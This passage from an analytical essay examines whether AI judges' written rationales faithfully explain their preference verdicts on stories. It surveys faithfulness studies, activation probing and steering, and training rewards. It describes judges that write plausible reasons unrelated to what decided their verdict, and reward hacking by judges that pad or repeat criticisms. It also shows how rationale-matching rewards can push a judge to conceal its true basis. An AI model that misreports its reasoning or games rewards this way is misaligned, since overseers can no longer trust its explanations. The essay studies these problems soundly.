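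This explanation may account for little here, because Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. If the grades for individual comparisons were that strongly correlated, changing the weights would hardly affect the verdict, and R² for the imaginary judge would be about 0.97.

Another explanation is that software failed to read some of the grades, which Feuer and colleagues then counted as "no preference". Between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's grades were unreadable, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's. Similarly, in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), software could not read about 24% of one judge's verdicts until the researchers enforced a fixed output format. Failures like these make a judge look less consistent than it is. But in the two set-ups where DeepSeek-R1-32B answered without reasoning and scored lowest, about 13%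 and 17% of grades were unreadable. If those failures were random, they would lower R² by perhaps a third at most, which is not enough to explain a value of 0.10.

Random variation in the judge's grades would also lower R², as would leaving out criteria that the judge uses. If a form for stories asks about imagery and plot but not humour, a judge that prefers the funnier story cannot record that reason. Its grades may be honest answers to the form's questions and still not explain its verdict.

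Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, generally attribute low schematic adherence to weaknesses in the benchmark's design. But the design can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B got very different results with the same form.

A high R² would not prove that the grades are faithful either. A judge might form a general impression of which text is better and then choose grades to match it. The grades would then predict the verdict almost perfectly without influencing it. The close correlations between criteria are consistent with this, but they could also arise because better responses tend to be better in most respects.

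## Whether writing reasons first makes them the cause of the verdict

If a judge can form an overall impression and then choose scores to match it, an obvious remedy is to make it write its reasons before its verdict. A language model produces text one piece at a time and computes each piece from everything before it, so when the judge names story B, it computes that verdict from text that includes its remark about the fully drawn god. The hope is that writing the rationale is how the judge decides, so the rationale can hardly misdescribe the decision.

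The argument has two gaps. The judge can still see both stories when it gives its verdict, so it may ignore the reasons it wrote. And even if it relies on those reasons, something else may have led it to write them.

Three new hypothetical judges, U, V and W, compare the pair from the earlier examples, in which A has better imagery, B has a better plot, and A is longer. Each writes "A has the better imagery" and then picks A. U compares the imagery, and what it writes leads it to pick A. V settles on A because A is longer, and would pick A whatever it wrote. W leans towards A because A is longer, so it looks for something to praise in A, and writing that praise leads it to pick A.

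| Judge | Verdict if someone replaces its reason with "B has the better plot" | Verdict if someone makes the stories equally long |
|---|---|---|
| U | B | A |
| V | A | B |
| W | B | B |

Only U fits the hopeful argument. W's written reason does cause its verdict, but readers can't tell from it that length mattered. Replacing the reason shows that V doesn't fit the argument but can't show this for W, so a tester also has to edit the stories.

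### Stopping a model before it finishes reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, developed an early test of whether models rely on the reasoning they write. They had a 175-billion-parameter model reason about multiple-choice questions, usually for three to six sentences, then cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning probably didn't affect the answer.

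The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model is long out of date, but the reasoning came first in both cases, so the result still shows that order alone doesn't determine whether reasoning affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues add that reasoning can be faithful even if the model had already reached its answer. For example, V's rationale would be faithful if V wrote "A is longer".

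AI judges also seem to vary in how much their verdicts depend on writing reasons first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that wrote an explanation before the verdict with the same judges answering immediately. Most became less consistent without the explanation. On difficult pairs, the effect depended on the model. Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while some stronger models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved.

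Forcing a judge to answer early can create a verdict that it would not otherwise have given. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied judges that sometimes write other words before naming a winner. On 924 pairs of responses where this happened, they also checked which response the judge would name if it had to answer at once. This forced answer mostly favoured whichever response came first. Swapping the order of the responses changed the forced answer on 89.7% of the pairs, but changed the verdict given after writing on only 47.5%. On such pairs, the judge may not have had an earlier verdict for its reasons to overturn.

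When the judges did open with a verdict, the reasoning they wrote next led them to the other response on 0 to 5.5% of pairs. So writing can reverse even a verdict the judge has already stated, but it rarely does.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning starts

Researchers can also look for an answer in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, before it writes anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded the activations of five small models just before they began to reason about yes-or-no questions. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for questions it answered "no". They used the difference as a probe, which predicts the model's answer to a new question from how closely its activations point in the same direction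 as that difference.

They scored the probes by AUC, the measure that Arunkumar used for text-only raters, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Question | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Is this behaviour socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

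The probes did worst on logic, where reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy most. They were almost perfect on social acceptability, which is probably the closest of the four to choosing between stories, because people can reasonably disagree about it.

Finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained probes on the activations of 64 AI judges. On pairs designed to mislead judges, the probes matched human preferences more often than the judges' verdicts did. The study leaves open whether the judges used the information the probes found.

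Cox and colleagues therefore tried to change the answers by steering the models, which means pushing a model's activations along the probe's direction while it writes. This often flipped the answer, and more often than equally large pushes in random directions did. In one example, a steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the answer that followed from this. In other cases, the model stated only true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

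A judge that leaned towards one story early on would rarely need to invent anything, because it could usually find something true to praise in either story. Its rationale could then be as sound as judge R's.

Steering doesn't prove that a model decided early. Cox and colleagues kept steering the model until it had given its answer, so they may have influenced the answer directly. They also tested mostly small models from 2024. In the one model they tested that was trained to reason at length, a probe could predict answers to some extent, but steering rarely changed them.

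In a separate experiment, they replaced the reasoning behind correct answers with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. But when they substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. A model can therefore be able to reach an answer without written reasoning and still change it when given misleading reasoning. So if replacing a judge's reasons changes its verdict, the new reasons had an effect, but the judge might have reached its original verdict without the original reasons.

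*Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) also suggests that models have settled habits of reasoning on subjective tasks. It tested how well six models identified the emotions or moral values in short texts, using prompts that contained worked examples with an expert's reasoning. Writing reasons first greatly helped the smallest model to identify emotions, but hardly helped the larger ones.

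The researchers then scrambled the examples so that the texts, reasons and labels no longer matched. The larger models' usual answers were closer to their answers to these scrambled prompts than to the human labels. Most of the reasoning still looked sensible. For one OpenAI model given scrambled examples, the annotators found 89% of the reasoning about emotions and 81% of the reasoning about morality reasonable. The models seem to have relied on what they already associated with the task, both to reason and to answer. The experiment can't show whether the reasoning influenced the answers, so it doesn't distinguish V from W.

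### A changed criterion that reached the verdict

If a judge ignored its own reasoning, giving it the reasoning from a different evaluation would have no effect. Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Judging in Latent Space* with a judge that compares two responses using a list of criteria. For 398 pairs, they changed one criterion so that it favoured a particular response. For a question about who created Superman, they changed a criterion from conciseness to thorough detail, which favoured the longer response.

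Yuan and colleagues measured the judge's preference in log-odds. Under the changed criterion, the preference for the favoured response rose by 4.58 on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 99% preference. They then restored the original criterion but gave the judge the reasoning it had produced under the changed one. The preference still rose by 2.75, enough to move an even choice to 94%. Reasoning produced under a paraphrase of the criterion had a much smaller effect.

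This is good evidence that a judge's reasoning can make a criterion affect its verdict, but it doesn't show that judges usually need to reason. Yuan and colleagues also trained a judge of the same size to give only a verdict, and compared it with one that wrote out its reasons. The two were about equally accurate on ordinary conversations. The verdict-only judge was 3 points less accurate on a harder set and 5 points more accurate on another. Judges with similar accuracy can still give different verdicts on individual pairs.

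The reasoning in the Superman experiment was also unreadable, because this judge saves time by producing a series of vectors instead of sentences. Each vector blends the numerical representations of several possible words. Yuan and colleagues had to train a separate model to turn such vectors into text.

### Text that drives a computation without describing it

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that ordinary sentences can work like a series of vectors, which nobody would mistake for an explanation. They imagine someone who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of it every ten seconds. Between lapses, this person can read the board and add one word. The words let the person continue, but they may leave out most of the thinking, and they may be abbreviations that only that person understands.

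A language model is in a similar position. Levy and colleagues describe its work as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

where *S*ₖ is the text so far, *M* is one run of the model, and ⊕ adds the new piece to the end. Only the text passes from one run to the next, so it has to contain whatever the next run needs. It doesn't have to describe what happened in the previous one.

They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can calculate 42 from the five numbers before it:

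1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program needs the earlier numbers, but someone who sees only those numbers can't tell how it used them. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes down and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. It would work just as well, but the numbers it wrote down (11, 11, 12, 15, 24) would mislead anyone who took them literally.

A judge's remark about imagery could likewise affect the verdict without meaning to the judge what it means to readers. Suppose W would pick A after writing any favourable remark about it. The words "A has the better imagery" would then act like a tick beside A's name, causing the verdict even though the imagery itself played no part.

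The studies that Levy and colleagues cite show that reasoning text is often unfaithful, not that it always is, so they go too far when they say flatly that it is not a faithful explanation. They themselves suggest that training on human language may incline models to use words in their ordinary senses. Lanham and colleagues also found that models performed about as well when someone paraphrased their reasoning. This is evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but not against W's tick, because a paraphrase of praise for A still praises A.

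Also, a rationale claims only that certain features of the stories mattered. The earlier Catalan numbers are a true but partial explanation of the program's output in the same sense, because changing the 14 to 15 would make the program produce 44 instead of 42.

Levy and colleagues doubt that the same words can fully serve as both notes for a computation and a description of it, because the most useful notes may not be the clearest description. This problem is more serious for a long calculation than for a judge that has to identify which of a few qualities decided its verdict.

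### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

One way to strengthen the link between reasons and verdict is to stop the judge from revising its reasons. Tapwal and colleagues, whose cue tests on summaries were described earlier, compared this approach with two others, using five small judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of their experiments, the two summaries in each pair were paraphrases with the same content. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

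The judges followed three protocols:

- In direct judging, the judge gives a verdict and then a brief explanation.
- In criterion-guided judging, it considers accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding.
- In evidence-first judging, it writes notes on each criterion and supports them with quotations. It can't edit these notes afterwards, and has to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

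The researchers labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older summarizing program. They first reversed the labels, then corrected them and asked for a new verdict. In another experiment, they padded one summary with fluent but redundant text.

| Protocol | Verdicts that changed after the correction | Verdicts that shifted towards the padded summary |
|---|---|---|
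| Direct | 76–85% | 4–11% |
| Criterion-guided | 76–82% | 9–14% |
| Evidence-first | 5–22% | 0–2% |

Thinking about criteria didn't protect the judges from the labels, and it made them more susceptible to padding. This may be because a longer summary looks more complete, and completeness was one of the criteria. If so, the judges' reasons could have caused their verdicts and still been a poor guide to the summaries.

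Evidence-first judging looks much better partly because these judges usually declared a tie, which left them few preferences to change. Without labels, they declared ties on 82% to 94% of pairs. A tie was probably the right answer for paraphrases, and they kept giving it when labels were added, whereas criterion-guided judges mostly abandoned their ties. But a judge that nearly always declares a tie would be of little use to a developer who excludes tied responses from training.

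The criterion-guided results are a poor test of writing reasons first. Tapwal and colleagues say that these judges took notes and assigned scores before deciding, but the prompt they print requires the verdict before the explanation.

Some direct-judging results are also hard to reconcile. Mistral-7B picked the first summary in all 1,000 comparisons with correct labels and in all 1,000 with reversed labels, yet 76% of its verdicts changed after the correction. The labels alone can't easily explain this. The judge may have changed its verdicts because the correction implied that its first answer was wrong, much as the judges in Wu's study changed theirs when a user urged them to reconsider.

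The paper gives no confidence intervals. The gap between 76% and 22% is too large to be chance if each figure covers hundreds of pairs, but the smaller differences in padding may not be reliable. The researchers also tried only one set of prompts, so different wording might have changed the results.

### A definition that faithful reasons can fail

Tapwal and colleagues also offer a formal definition of faithfulness. In words, an explanation is faithful if

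Pr(verdict | texts, explanation) = Pr(verdict | texts)

The left side is the probability of a verdict given both the texts and the explanation, and the right side is its probability given the texts alone. The definition requires the two to be equal, so the explanation must add no information about the verdict beyond what the texts contain. This is meant to rule out explanations that reflect outside influences, such as labels.

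But the equation fails when reasons cause verdicts. Half the time, a variant of judge T, which found the two stories equally good, writes about A's imagery and then picks A because of what it wrote. The other half, it writes about B's plot and picks B for that reason. Someone who knows only the stories gives A a 50% chance, but reading the praise for A's imagery raises that to 100%. The definition therefore counts the explanation as unfaithful, even though it describes exactly how the judge decided.

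Judge R passes even though its verdict depends only on length. It always writes that A has the better imagery and always picks A, so the probability is 100% on both sides.

The definition also can't distinguish between judges in this experiment. The researchers removed random variation from the judges' answers, so a given prompt always produced the same explanation and the same verdict. For any fixed prompt, the two sides of the equation are therefore either both 0 or both 1, and every judge counts as faithful.

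The definition is better at detecting outside influences, but an honest judge can fail it. A judge that admits "I picked A because it is newer" reveals a date that isn't in the texts, which makes its verdict easier to predict, so it fails. Tapwal and colleagues consider the definition hard to verify directly and measure the effects of labels and padding instead, so their results don't depend on it.

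### People who write their reasons first

Psychologists have tested what happens when people give their reasons before choosing. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed five posters to 43 students at the University of Virginia. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter then left the room while each student chose a poster to take home.

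Twenty of the 21 students who had not given reasons for their tastes (95%) took a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had (64%). When the researchers telephoned about 25 days later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to a temporary change in how much weight people give to different features of what they are choosing. As in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, people give reasons that sound plausible, and these also tend to be easy to put into words. Someone may enjoy a Monet but find it easiest to say that a haystack is a boring subject. That person then gives the subject more weight than usual when choosing. Over the following weeks, they return to their usual weights and become less satisfied with the choice.

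The evidence for the last step is thin. Among students who chose a painting, those who gave reasons were somewhat less satisfied than those who didn't, so switching to a humorous poster can't fully explain the lower satisfaction. The groups were also small, and the researchers reached only six of the eight students who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster.

The effect on the choice itself is clearer. Writing reasons first influenced what the students chose, which partly supports the hopeful argument. A student who took the cat after writing that it was funny may have explained that choice faithfully, but her reason would be a poor guide to what she would have chosen without writing anything.

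AI judges may change in a similar way. A story's plot is easier to describe than the rhythm of its sentences, so a judge that writes reasons first might give plot more weight than it otherwise would. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, although the judges that Fein and colleagues trained agreed with readers less often when the judges wrote reasons first. A developer who saves money by collecting verdicts without rationales should not rely on rationales from a separate run to learn what those verdicts reward, because even a faithful rationale may explain a verdict that the judge would not have reached without writing.

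## What training rewards when it scores verdicts or matches human reasons

What developers reward may affect whether a judge ends up like U, whose written reasons lead to its verdict, or like V, which would pick the same story whatever it wrote. Most developers reward only the verdict, but some have begun to reward reasons that resemble the ones people gave. Neither reward measures faithfulness, but the two have very different effects on an honest judge.

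### Rewarding the verdict alone

In verdict-only training, a judge earns 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. Training tries to maximize the expected value of this reward:

*J* = E[1(*v* = *ℓ*)]

Here *v* is the verdict, *ℓ* is the label, and 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the training pairs and the random variation in what the judge writes.

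The rationale does not appear in this formula, so the reward does not directly favour faithful or plausible rationales. Two judges that give the same verdicts with the same probabilities earn the same reward, whatever their rationales contain. Suppose the label for the pair from the earlier examples is A. Judge P picks A for its imagery, cites the imagery in its rationale, and earns 1. Judge R picks A because it is longer, but cites the imagery, and also earns 1. R would still earn 1 for picking A if its rationale cited length or had nothing to do with the stories.

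Training that scores only verdicts can still change rationales indirectly. In GRPO, a common training method, the judge writes several outputs for the same pair. Training makes every word of an output more likely if that output's reward was above the group's average, and less likely if it was below. Suppose a judge writes four outputs, and three pick A, the rewarded verdict, while one picks B. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.75, so all three outputs that picked A become more likely. If one of them praises A's imagery, another praises its length and the third misstates its plot, training reinforces all three rationales equally.

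If a judge's reasons influence its verdicts, as U's do, then over many pairs this process favours reasons that tend to lead to matching verdicts. In a judge like V, whose verdicts have another cause, it reinforces whatever text happened to come before a matching verdict. Bad reasoning can also be rewarded by luck, because a judge choosing between two responses can be right half the time by guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that bad reasoning rarely produces the right answer to a mathematics problem, because there are so many possible answers.

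### Sixty readers against forty

Verdict-only training also gives a judge no reason to report that readers disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer story A and 40 prefer story B, and each training label comes from one rater chosen at random. If the judge picks A with probability *q*, its expected reward is

0.6*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.2*q*

The judge scores highest by always picking A. Doing so scores 0.60, while picking A 60% of the time, as the raters did, scores only 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If the developers instead use the majority's choice as the label, always picking A scores 1 and picking it 60% of the time scores 0.60.

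The judge could still mention in its rationale that readers are split, but "about 60 readers in 100 would prefer A" receives no more reward than "A is plainly the better story".

Training on such labels can also remove the judge's own uncertainty. Judge T had a 50% probability of picking story A, so its most faithful rationale would have been that it could hardly separate the two stories. Training would push that probability towards 100%. "A was the clear winner" might then be a faithful account of how T decided, but it would still mislead readers about how far people agree.

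*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found something similar in models that learned to reason by being rewarded for answers that software can check. These models predicted the label most annotators chose better than they predicted how annotators split. When annotators disagreed widely, this kind of reasoning made the models significantly worse at predicting the disagreement. The study covered three annotation tasks and did not train story judges, so its evidence is indirect.

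### Judges that learned from verdicts

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on story pairs from LitBench. The judges that reasoned before answering received a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label and 0 otherwise, and had no examples of good reasoning to imitate. A bonus for matching the label in both story orders cancelled out when the training method standardized the rewards. The labels came from a larger judge that gives only verdicts and had itself learned from Reddit votes, so no stage of the training used anyone's reasons.

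Training made the judges better at matching the labels, which is what it rewarded. One 4-billion-parameter judge went from matching 60.0% of the labels to matching 83.2%. At every size, judges that reasoned first matched the labels more often than judges that gave only a letter. This is more encouraging than the results Fein and colleagues got from judges that wrote reasons.

But when Raychev and colleagues used both kinds of judge to train story-writing models, the letter-only judges produced the higher-rated model in seven of eight comparisons. The comparison is confounded because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods and the judge that rated the stories was also letter-only. A small follow-up with a different rater was inconclusive. Still, a developer should not assume that a judge with higher accuracy on a fixed set of stories will train a better story-writing model.

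Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Professional screenwriters had chosen the better one in each pair but had not said why. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to supply reasons by analysing the pairs, and kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the screenwriter's in both orders of presentation. They first trained their judge to imitate these analyses. They then trained it on other pairs, with a positive reward for a matching verdict and a negative one for a mismatch. The size of the reward depended partly on the model's certainty about its wording, but not on the content of its reasons.

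The finished judge agreed with people on 68% of test pairs. Its rationales derive from another model's reasons for reaching the same verdicts as the screenwriters, so they don't necessarily show what screenwriters look for.

Large developers use verdict-only training too. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA on one of its language models, describes a judge that reasons about the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring and ranking them. The judge's reward depends only on the scores, the ranking and the format. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used the same kind of judge to train a newer model.

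A developer can instead teach rationales by imitation alone. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, trained one model to justify whatever preference label it received, then trained a judge to imitate its justifications for about a million labelled pairs. In later rounds, the judge labelled new pairs, the first model justified those labels, and the judge learned from the results. These justifications are all post hoc, since the model that wrote them was given the verdict first. The paper describes that model's only task as "generating compelling and coherent proofs", which is close to a definition of plausibility. The judge learns to write such justifications before its verdict and may come to rely on them, but the training does not check whether it does.

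### Counting the reasons that people gave

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues measured how training on verdicts alone affects rationales. They started with 1,000 pairs of responses for which experts had recorded a preference and an explanation. GPT-5 split each explanation into three to seven reasons. A judge then listed its own reasons, from most to least important, and gave its verdict.

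Another language model compared the two lists. It looked for the judge's best match to each human reason and scored the match from 0 to 1, without letting any of the judge's reasons count twice. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovered:

RC = (1/*N*) Σ *S*ₖ / *H*ₖ

where *N* is the number of pairs, *S*ₖ is the total matching score for pair *k*, and *H*ₖ is the number of human reasons for that pair.

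In one pair, a user had asked for short advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100. The experts preferred response B and gave four reasons, including that A never named the product and ran over the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also picked B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the experts' four, while o3-mini's matched none because it had praised B's emoji and clear labelling. The best of the 19 models that Wang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.4 overall.

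They call o3-mini's pattern "deceptive alignment", meaning that it reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. Nothing in this example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything. If the emoji did sway its verdict, its rationale was faithful, and its reasons were "wrong" only in the sense that the annotators did not give them.

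To improve rationale consistency, Wang and colleagues trained judges with a combined reward:

reward = average precision × 1(*v* = *ℓ*)

Average precision, a measure from search engine research, is calculated by going through the judge's reasons in order. At each reason that matches one of the annotators' reasons, it takes the share of the judge's reasons so far that match. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of annotators' reasons. The reward is higher when the judge lists more of the annotators' reasons or lists them earlier. If the verdict differs from the label, the reward is zero.

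These are the rationale consistency scores before and after training:

| Judge | General requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| After verdict-only training | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| After training with the combined reward | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Both judges' verdicts improved almost identically during training, so the verdicts alone would not have shown how differently the judges' reasons changed. Wang and colleagues used another model to label flaws in each reason. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0% under verdict-only training but fell to 0.05% with the combined reward. Verdict-only training also produced more remarks about style alone and more claims that nobody could check against the responses.

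On creative writing, the score rose by only 0.014 from its starting point, on a test of 207 pairs, although it ended well above the verdict-only judge's score. The training data came from general requests, so the judge may have learned what annotators say about those and applied little of it to stories.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline. It measured the share of correct verdicts whose rationale missed the main point of a reference rationale. On one test set, verdict-only training raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of mismatched rationales rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. That share rose in five of the six combinations of model and test set.

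### Did the judges become less faithful?

Rationale consistency measures overlap with people's reasons, which is a form of plausibility, so these declines don't show that the rationales became less faithful. As with other plausibility scores, P and R would score the same because they wrote the same words.

Faithfulness can improve even as the score falls. Suppose that A's length determines the verdict. Before training, R praises A's imagery, as the annotators did, but after training it writes "A is longer". The new rationale scores lower because it no longer matches the annotators' reasons, but it is more faithful because it correctly states the basis for the verdict.

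Wang and colleagues suggest that the rise in one-sided praise shows that judges choose a winner first and then praise it, as V does. The data would also fit a judge that compares both responses carefully but mentions only the winner's merits. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change the reasons or the responses and see whether the verdict changes. In either case, the decline shows that the rationales became vaguer and harder to check, which makes them less useful to readers.

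An example from Lai and colleagues shows how easily the two criteria get mixed up. A user says that their presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list, while response B is clinical. The judge picks A and gives as its reason that the list is easy to scan, but the reason in the reference rationale is A's empathy. Lai and colleagues take mismatches like this as a sign that judges rely on superficial features. This inference only works if the judge's rationale is faithful, since the rationale is the evidence that the list mattered.

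Their training method gives this output a reward of 0, because it rewards a correct verdict only when the rationale matches the reference. So the judge learns not to cite the list as a reason. If it later cites A's empathy, a developer reading its rationales can't tell whether it has stopped preferring lists or has only stopped saying so.

The reference rationales also have a weakness when no verdict is objectively correct. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, and for much of the data it worked from the preference label alone. It was instructed to explain why the labelled response was superior, and to cite minor factors such as tone or formatting if there was no material difference. Given two equally good stories, it would still have given a reason why one won, and the judge would have been trained to match that reason.

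Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning may validly support the same verdict, but they consider this mostly a theoretical problem because strong models rarely miss the reference reasons. Gemini 3 Pro missed them in only 5.6% of its correct verdicts on the same test set, but it had also written the references and did the grading. GPT-5's reasoning version missed them in 11.7%, which is better evidence that strong models converge on the same reasons. But models could converge because they favor reasons that sound good in similar ways. The test sets also consist largely of requests where one response contains an error or ignores an instruction, so they provide little evidence of how much good readers would agree on their reasons for preferring a story.

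### What a judge earns by being honest

Suppose the annotators preferred story A and gave four reasons: its imagery, dialogue, ending and pace. A judge picks A and lists its imagery, its title and its dialogue, in that order. The reasons ranked 1 and 3 match human ones. One of the first one reasons matches, and two of the first three do, so the combined reward is

(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

R gets 0.42 for this list however it decided, even if it chose A for its length. If it had written only "I chose the longer one", and no annotator had mentioned length, it would get 0.

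*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a less strict reward. A judge earns 1 for a matching verdict, plus a bonus λ of up to 1 if its main points overlap enough with the annotators'. Overlap is measured by F1, which balances the share of the judge's points that match the annotators' and the share of the annotators' points that the judge recovers. In this example, F1 is 0.57, above the threshold of 0.5.

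| What decided the verdict | Reasons listed | Verdict | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery and dialogue | Imagery, title, dialogue | A | 1 | 0.42 | 1 + λ |
| Length | Imagery, title, dialogue | A | 1 | 0.42 | 1 + λ |
| Length | Length | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plot | Plot | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Verdict-only training neither rewards nor penalizes honesty, since R earns 1 whether or not it discloses that length decided the verdict. With the bonus, R earns less if it discloses this. With the combined reward, R loses the entire reward for disclosing it, so a truthful account of a matching verdict earns no more than a verdict that differs from the label.

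Partial honesty also lowers the reward. Suppose length mattered most to a judge, but imagery and dialogue also counted. If the judge lists length, imagery, title and dialogue, the matches move to ranks 2 and 4, and the combined reward falls to (1/2 + 2/4)/4 = 0.25. The judge can get back to 0.42 by leaving out length or listing it last, as though it had mattered least.

The combined reward also encourages a judge to list reasons it never used. If the judge adds the ending as a fourth reason, its reward rises from 0.42 to 0.60, because an annotator mentioned the ending. If it adds something that no annotator mentioned, its reward normally stays the same, because average precision only counts the share of matching reasons at ranks where a match occurs. Wang and colleagues limit the number of reasons during testing but not during training.

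*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes judges exploiting rewards of this kind. When the reward depended only on how many of the human points a judge recovered, the judge learned to produce far too many criticisms, and its benchmark results got worse. After the researchers switched to F1, judges trained for a long time repeated the same criticism over and over. Wang and colleagues' one-to-one matching should prevent repeated reasons from earning extra reward, but it doesn't stop a judge from guessing what annotators will say.

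The combined reward can still encourage balanced rationales. The experts who preferred response B for the Tips advertisements also criticized it for leaving out an idea the user had asked for, so a judge that picks B can earn some reward for mentioning that fault, which it never could under verdict-only training.

### Could matching people's reasons change how a judge decides?

A defender of these rewards can fairly object that the example of R assumes R will go on choosing by length and learn only to talk about imagery. R writes its reasons before its verdict, so if it learns to look for what annotators notice, it may start to choose on that basis. Its rationale about imagery would then be true.

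The benchmark results support this reply. Wang and colleagues compared judges trained with the combined reward to judges trained the same way but rewarded only for their verdicts. On JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can recognize the better answer to hard problems, the smaller model's accuracy was 79.1% with the combined reward and 70.0% with the verdict-only reward. The larger model's was 82.0% and 75.7%. JudgeBench scores only verdicts, so a judge that had only learned to phrase its reasons differently would not have scored higher. The combined reward must have changed how the judges reached at least some of their verdicts.

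The evidence is weaker for stories. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, removing the bonus for human-like reasons lowered a 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy across seven test sets from 63.4% to 61.6%. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, but its results for the individual test sets average 63.4%.) On LitBench, the story test set, the bonus made almost no difference: accuracy was 65.8% with it and 65.4% without it.

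A model that Wang and colleagues trained with their judge's verdicts scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of a benchmark, compared with 62.0% for a model trained with the verdict-only judge. They attribute the improvement to requirements hidden in the prompts, such as word limits and elements that a story must include. Checking these requirements more carefully makes a judge better, but they are the parts of creative writing where a response can be objectively wrong.

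A further experiment counts against the reply. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the judge only for giving reasons like the annotators', it began to give verdicts inconsistent with its reasons. Learning to give human reasons therefore does not ensure that a judge will base its verdicts on them.

The combined reward adds an incentive to get the verdict right, and using the reasons may be the easiest way to do that. But the formula multiplies a score for the reasons by a score for the verdict, and neither score depends on whether the reasons led to the verdict. A judge could therefore get the maximum reward by predicting the annotators' choice in one way and their reasons in another. Wang and colleagues say they want a judge's rationale to make its verdict necessary, but their reward doesn't measure whether it does. They also report the reasons-only experiment in two sentences and give no figures,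 so it is hard to say how often the verdicts didn't match the reasons.

The higher accuracy on JudgeBench is compatible with the failure of the reasons-only reward. Training on human reasons can make a judge examine responses more carefully and reach better verdicts without making the reasons it lists an accurate account of what decided any particular verdict.

### Reasons and stories that the data leaves out

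Models edited the annotators' comments to produce the human reasons in these experiments. Wang and colleagues told GPT-5 to keep specific problems that it could support with evidence from the evaluation, and to remove subjective or vague comments. GPT-5 dropped one expert's remark that a response was better because it was "less subjective". For creative writing, another model merged the annotators' comments and resolved conflicts between them. In one case, it removed praise for smooth, fluent language but kept the complaint that a text wrongly described a device called Oz as a professor.

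This filtering makes sense for giving judges clear targets, but many people's real reasons for preferring a story are subjective. It might remove the student readers' remarks that one humble-god story was more engaging or that the other made a death more profound. A judge that gave the same reasons would then get no reward for them, even if they were faithful.

The creative-writing test also leaves out the pairs that matter most here, because Wang and colleagues kept only the 207 of 350 samples on which their annotators agreed. These include popular science articles and film reviews as well as fiction. The fall from 0.239 to 0.168 was therefore measured on samples where people agreed on the better text and could point to specific faults, so it is little evidence of how training affects rationales when good readers disagree.

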